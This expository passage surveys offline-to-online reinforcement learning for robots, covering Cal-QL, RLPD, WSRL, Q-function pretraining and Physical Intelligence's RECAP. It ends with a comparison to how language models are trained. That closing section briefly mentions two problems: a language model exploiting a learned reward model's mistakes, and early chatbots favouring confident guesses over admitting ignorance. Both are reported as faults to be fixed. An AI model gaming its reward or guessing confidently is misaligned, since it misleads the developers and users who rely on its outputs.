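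The training data already included the four household tasks, performed in other rooms. To test new tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the full model on four that were absent from their own robot data, including refilling a printer. With an average of under ten hours of demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, the policy that Kareer and colleagues used to study transfer from human video. With four times as much data, the success rates were 85% and 53%, according to the project page for Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). There were only ten attempts per task, and the two policies differ in design as well as in pretraining.

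New combinations of familiar skills remain difficult. On a benchmark of simulated kitchens, the policy succeeded in 80.2% of single-skill tasks and 57.1% of longer tasks that it had trained on, but only 32.1% of longer tasks with unfamiliar combinations. The best earlier method in the comparison succeeded in 14.9% of these.

People made these recordings to train robots, so the data are much closer to a large set of demonstrations than to an unselected log. The experiment supports Levine's first step, that large and varied data help. It does not test the fourth, that data from any source will do, and Abe and colleagues found that adding suboptimal data made it harder for robots to share what they learned. The experiment on these recordings also does not test whether training an agent to bring about outcomes carries over more than training it to copy. That would require training the same network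 on the same large log, including failed attempts, once with each objective.

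## What the agent must still learn by acting

An agent can learn things by acting that it can't learn from its log. If the delivery robot went to the ramp once, it would find out that the ramp is closed. Online fine-tuning trains a pretrained agent further on experience it collects itself. With this training, OpenAI's Minecraft agent went from chopping down trees to making diamond pickaxes. But many pretrained agents get worse when online fine-tuning starts, and some never recover.

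### Why practice can make an agent worse

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) used four offline methods to pretrain a simulated robot arm to pick up and place an object. All four reached about half the best possible score. When practice began, TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC, a weighted-cloning method, improved only slowly. CQL lost much of what it had learned and needed much of the practice to return to its starting score.

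CQL's pessimism caused the drop. Suppose a strong penalty leaves the Customer exit with an estimated value of 0.3 instead of 1. The robot still takes that exit because it estimates lower values for the others. Now suppose the ramp is open after all and leads to a neighbour who accepts parcels for a reward of 0.4. Once the robot has tried the ramp, it prefers the ramp to the Customer exit, which is actually better, until further visits to the Customer correct that estimate too. In the experiment, CQL's performance recovered as its values rose to the true range.

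Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) stops the penalty from pushing values below what the drivers earned. The penalty becomes

average of max[Q(s, a), V(s)] over the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions in s

where V(s) is the drivers' average return from state s, which the log supplies directly. At the Junction this is 0.5, so the penalty no longer pushes the Customer exit below 0.5, and a reward of 0.4 on the ramp doesn't tempt the robot. A reward of 0.6 still could.

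The table gives average scores on 11 simulated tasks. SAC is a standard online algorithm without pessimism.

| Method | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 |
| CQL, then SAC | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |
| SAC from scratch, with the old data | – | 23 |
| SAC from scratch | – | 4 |

An agent's score before practice does not reliably predict its score afterwards. IQL started highest but finished 21 points below Cal-QL. Cal-QL's calibration mattered most when the logged data had little variety. On a varied maze log, CQL and Cal-QL did equally well, but when every logged route ran between the same two points, CQL's performance dropped and did not recover.

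### Keeping the old data, or the old policy

Training from scratch avoids the problem of losing pretrained skills. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) presents RLPD, a method that starts with random networks and draws half of every training batch from the old log and half from new experience. RLPD needs no pessimism because the agent can test the actions it overvalues.

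Estimates can still run out of control before the agent has tested them. RLPD therefore rescales the value network's internal features φ to a fixed length. If the last layer computes Q as w·φ and φ has a length of at most 1, then

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every action, including those outside the log. The ramp can still have an inflated value, but not an unlimited one. RLPD also trains many value networks together and updates them several times per step. It builds on SAC and beat earlier published results, sometimes by a factor of 2.5, so these details account for much of its success.

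RLPD's results raise the question of why one would pretrain offline if an agent can do better by starting from scratch with the log in its buffer. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, instead pretrained on the log and then discarded it. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two standard methods, CQL and IQL, fell to nearly zero and stayed low. A third, Cal-QL, recovered from its drop but hardly improved on its starting level.

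Zhou and colleagues describe a downward spiral in value estimates. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the Junction slightly off the drivers' usual line, where pessimistic training has lowered the estimated value of its next action to 0.1. The target for the drive from Dock A is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, although the true value is 0.9. Temporal-difference learning passes the underestimate back to earlier states, and the policy changes before the values recover. Including old data in each batch would keep the estimates from falling, but continued pessimistic training on that data slows later learning.

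The proposed remedy, WSRL, first runs the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 warm-up steps. The agent then trains on this new data with SAC and no pessimism. In a peg-insertion task on a physical robot arm, the offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. A robot method based on RLPD, with the same offline data in its buffer, had no successes after 50 minutes.

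Neither approach is always better. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports that WSRL easily beat RLPD in a large maze but lost to it by a wide margin at moving a ball with a simulated hand. The paper proposes comparing the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the log, then relying on the policy or the log, whichever has the higher return. The table shows how often each approach won in 63 combinations of dataset and pretraining method.

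| Before practice | Relying on the policy won | About equal | Relying on the data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than the log | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Log better than the policy | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule correctly predicted the result in 45 of the 63 cases and predicted the opposite in three. Measuring the policy's return requires a few trial runs. The average return is also a poor indicator of coverage, as the combination-lock example showed.

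Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, tested three choices separately: whether to start from pretrained weights, whether to keep the pessimistic penalty and whether to keep the old data. Each choice helped on one task and hurt on another. They conclude that engineers should monitor whether the old knowledge still helps as the agent practises, rather than look for one method that works best on every task, but no general tool for such monitoring exists yet.

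### Whether to pretrain the Q-function

Zhou and colleagues found that starting from the pretrained policy was crucial for fast learning, while the pretrained Q-function helped mainly in mazes. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, examined the Q-function's contribution more closely. They cloned a policy from demonstrations and fine-tuned it starting with either a Q-function pretrained on the demonstrations by temporal-difference learning or a random one.

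Both versions used EXPO, an algorithm that samples several actions from the policy and makes a slightly adjusted copy of each. The agent takes whichever of these actions has the highest Q-value, so a good Q-function should help from the first step. Three of the six tasks came from Robomimic, Mandlekar and colleagues' benchmark: lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a square peg. The other three came from OGBench: one with two cubes, one with drawers and other objects, and the 24-button puzzle.

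Pretraining the Q-function brought little or no benefit. On some tasks it gave a modest early lead that later disappeared, and on several it made learning worse. The result was the same with 20 updates per step, and with RLPD in place of EXPO. However, the buffer for online training started with the demonstrations, so a randomly initialised Q-function could also learn from them once online training began. The experiment therefore shows that learning values from the demonstrations in advance helped little or not at all, not that the demonstrations are useless for learning values.

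Dong and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches the agent the wrong values for fine-tuning. A Q-function learned from demonstrations estimates the return from taking an action and then continuing as the demonstrators would, but fine-tuning requires the return from taking that action and then following the improved policy. The robot in the earlier example went to the Depot because of the same mismatch, since it valued the Junction as if it would keep copying the drivers.

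To test this, they trained a policy until it succeeded nearly every time and pretrained its Q-function until it stopped changing. They then took pairs of actions, one from this policy and one from an agent that had mastered the task through reinforcement learning, and counted how often the pretrained Q-function and one learned online each gave the second action a higher value. The results were close but not the same, even with such a good starting policy.

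A single policy also tends to choose nearly the same action every time it is in a given state. If every logged trip turns towards the Customer at the Junction, a network can learn that the Junction is worth 1 without learning that its exits differ in value. The pretrained Q-functions had this problem, as their values hardly varied between actions.

The researchers tried three ways of improving the Q-function offline:

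- training EXPO's adjustments on the demonstrations before practice
- training a separate policy to maximise Q while staying close to the clone, much as Flow Q-Learning does
- moving the policy's actions directly towards higher Q-values

None of the three improved the final success rate or brought the preferences closer to those of the online Q-function. They all maximise values that the network learned from the same narrow set of actions, so they add no evidence about other actions.

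More varied new experience did help. The researchers trained several policies on the same demonstrations, ran each one and put all their attempts in the buffer before fine-tuning. Because the policies differed slightly, the Q-function was trained on several actions in similar states. Performance averaged 1.26 times that with a pretrained Q-function. It generally rose with the number of policies when the total number of attempts was fixed, and was best with five. With no extra policies, the method is the same as Zhou and colleagues' warm-up.

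These tests used small policies and 10 to 100 demonstrations per task, all successful. The maze logs in Zhou and colleagues' study covered far more alternatives, and there a pretrained Q-function did speed up learning. Both findings fit the view that pretraining a Q-function helps when the log contains good and bad actions to compare. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a large robot policy with a log that contains many failures.

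### A robot that practises making coffee

Physical Intelligence has combined offline learning with practice on a much larger policy, π∗0.6, a successor to π0.5. Its method, RECAP, trains a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026, *π∗0.6*).

To identify which movements helped, RECAP first trains a value model to predict the total remaining reward from the images and the instruction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. In a successful attempt, the remaining reward is therefore minus the number of steps left. The training targets are observed outcomes, so the model avoids the build-up of errors in temporal-difference learning.

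The *advantage* of a stretch of N steps compares what happened with what the value model expected:

A = rewards over the N steps + V(state afterwards) − V(state before)

Suppose the value model predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps to finish. If it predicts 40 more after the robot has taken 50, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead. If it predicts 70 more, the advantage is −20. A robot that picks up the coffee holder at a bad angle may fail only later, when it tries to insert the holder into the machine. A good value model lowers its value estimate at the grasp, which attributes the failure to the grasp.

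The policy receives a text label that says whether each action's advantage was above a threshold for that task. It learns from all the data, good and bad, and after training it always receives the positive label. Unlike the return conditioning described earlier, this method can give a positive label to a good grasp in an attempt that later failed, although a lucky movement can still get one too.

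Training then proceeds in stages:

1. The value model and the policy learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks on many robots.
2. The policy trains on demonstrations of one task, all with the positive label.
3. The robot attempts the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake, and these corrections also get the positive label.
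4. The researchers retrain the value model and the policy on all the data for the task, starting again from the pretrained versions. They then repeat the third stage if necessary.

The value model estimates returns under the policies that produced its data. Dong and colleagues blame this property for the failure of pretrained Q-functions. In RECAP, however, each round adds data from the latest policy and updates the model.

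Throughput is the number of successes per hour. The table shows what practice added to a policy that had completed the first two stages.

| Task | New experience | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Box assembly | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput fell at first, then doubled in the second round; about 90% success at folding and labelling |
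| Varied laundry | Attempts and corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Espresso | Attempts and corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved, to under 10% |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

Most of the espresso gain probably came from speed. If failures fell from about 20% to 10%, successes rose only from 80% to 90%, which is far too little to double throughput. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), reports that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled, but that is inconsistent with the failure rates in the paper.

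The offline stage's contribution is less clear than the effect of practice, which was measured in comparisons that start from the same policy. An earlier version of the paper, *π∗0.6* (2025), reports that offline reinforcement learning followed by task demonstrations beat ordinary pretraining followed by the same demonstrations. But the main comparisons set the policy trained with both offline reinforcement learning and task demonstrations against a supervised one trained without the demonstrations, so they don't separate the effects of the two.

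Practice includes the robot's own attempts and human corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, a version trained without the robot's own attempts did worse, and two rounds of practice without corrections still improved throughput by half. Amin and colleagues found that the balance varies between tasks and that using both generally works best. Training on the same data with weighted cloning instead reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower robot.

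The final policy made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. But people still had to judge attempts, reset the scene and correct mistakes. The robot also has no deliberate exploration strategy and relies on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions. The researchers tested each policy where the robot had practised, so the results do not show how well the improvement carries over to other places.

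New experience can also help through plain imitation. Weave is a company whose robots fold laundry. Adding its data to the pretraining of the supervised π0.6 halved the number of times per load that a remote worker had to step in (Physical Intelligence, 2026).

### Language models as cloned writers

Language models learn in a similar order. In pretraining, a model predicts the next word of text by experts, beginners and people who are wrong, which makes it a behavioural clone of writers of mixed quality. *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (Vedder, 2026) describes how developers later filtered the text. Removing repeated passages, cookie notices and similar clutter cut one web archive from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes.

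Vedder traces several faults of early chatbots to imitation. A confident guess usually shares more words with the right answer than "I don't know" does, so training favoured guessing. Chatbots also treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence, like the copy in the prize-and-frog example. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded for the final answer, so it gets no reward if it never corrects an early mistake. Vedder says this largely removed both faults, though recent models still sometimes guess.

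In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether this second stage adds abilities or selects ones the model already has. Ni's *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* (2026) mostly supports selection. It cites evidence that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing behaviours more frequent, although very long training can go further. The limited number of practice attempts helps explain this. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in ten tries will have about 100 successes to learn from, while one that solves it once in a million will almost certainly have none.

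But when a solution has many steps, selection can teach a model to do something it almost never did before, even though no single step is new. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the proof about 35% of the time.

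The training design also affects the answer. Developers often penalise a model for departing from its pretrained behaviour, which by itself makes selection more likely. Ma and colleagues cite work in which removing this penalty improved reasoning on tasks with checkable answers. When the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, the penalty is still needed to keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

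### How much to leave to experience

Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with imitation on a very large scale and then reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator. In Vedder's view, people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task until it is reliable, so it has to practise by itself. Vedder cites GPT-6 Astra as a sign that the imitation stage is under way, since it trained partly on first-person video and data from remote-controlled robots and can perform basic robot tasks without further training.

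The simulation half is less certain. BFM-Zero transferred humanoid skills from simulation to a physical robot, but Ma and colleagues cite robotics work in which fine-tuning the whole policy succeeded in simulation and collapsed on real hardware. Cloth and liquids are also harder to simulate than walking. π∗0.6 learned to handle both on physical robots, using hundreds of attempts per round on the tasks with reported counts. That is practical for a few tasks, but Vedder's objection about human effort still applies to thousands of tasks.

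Ni, who also worked on NEUBAY, argues that offline learning should prepare an agent to remember what it has tried, explore actions it is uncertain about and correct its mistakes. If a good action is missing from the log, a pessimistic policy gives it almost no probability, so the agent may never try it in later practice. Ni would therefore judge a pretrained policy by how much it improves with experience, but still considers pessimism appropriate when the policy cannot adapt after deployment.

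Dong and colleagues found that more varied attempts helped, which supports this position to some extent. Cal-QL is a counterexample to the stronger form of the position, because it is pessimistic and still improved from 44 to 90 with practice. The two-slot-machine example and the NEUBAY experiments tested agents that adapt through memory, so they do not show that Ni's approach makes later fine-tuning more effective.

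The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton put the most weight on practice, describing an "era of experience" in which agents keep learning from data that their own actions generate. As Ni presents the case, a policy that learns only from a log is limited by what the log contains and stops improving once it is in use. Experience removes both limits in principle, but the agent first has to succeed often enough to learn from it. In Nakamoto and colleagues' tests on 11 tasks, the reinforcement-learning algorithm SAC scored 4 out of 100 when trained without any old data.
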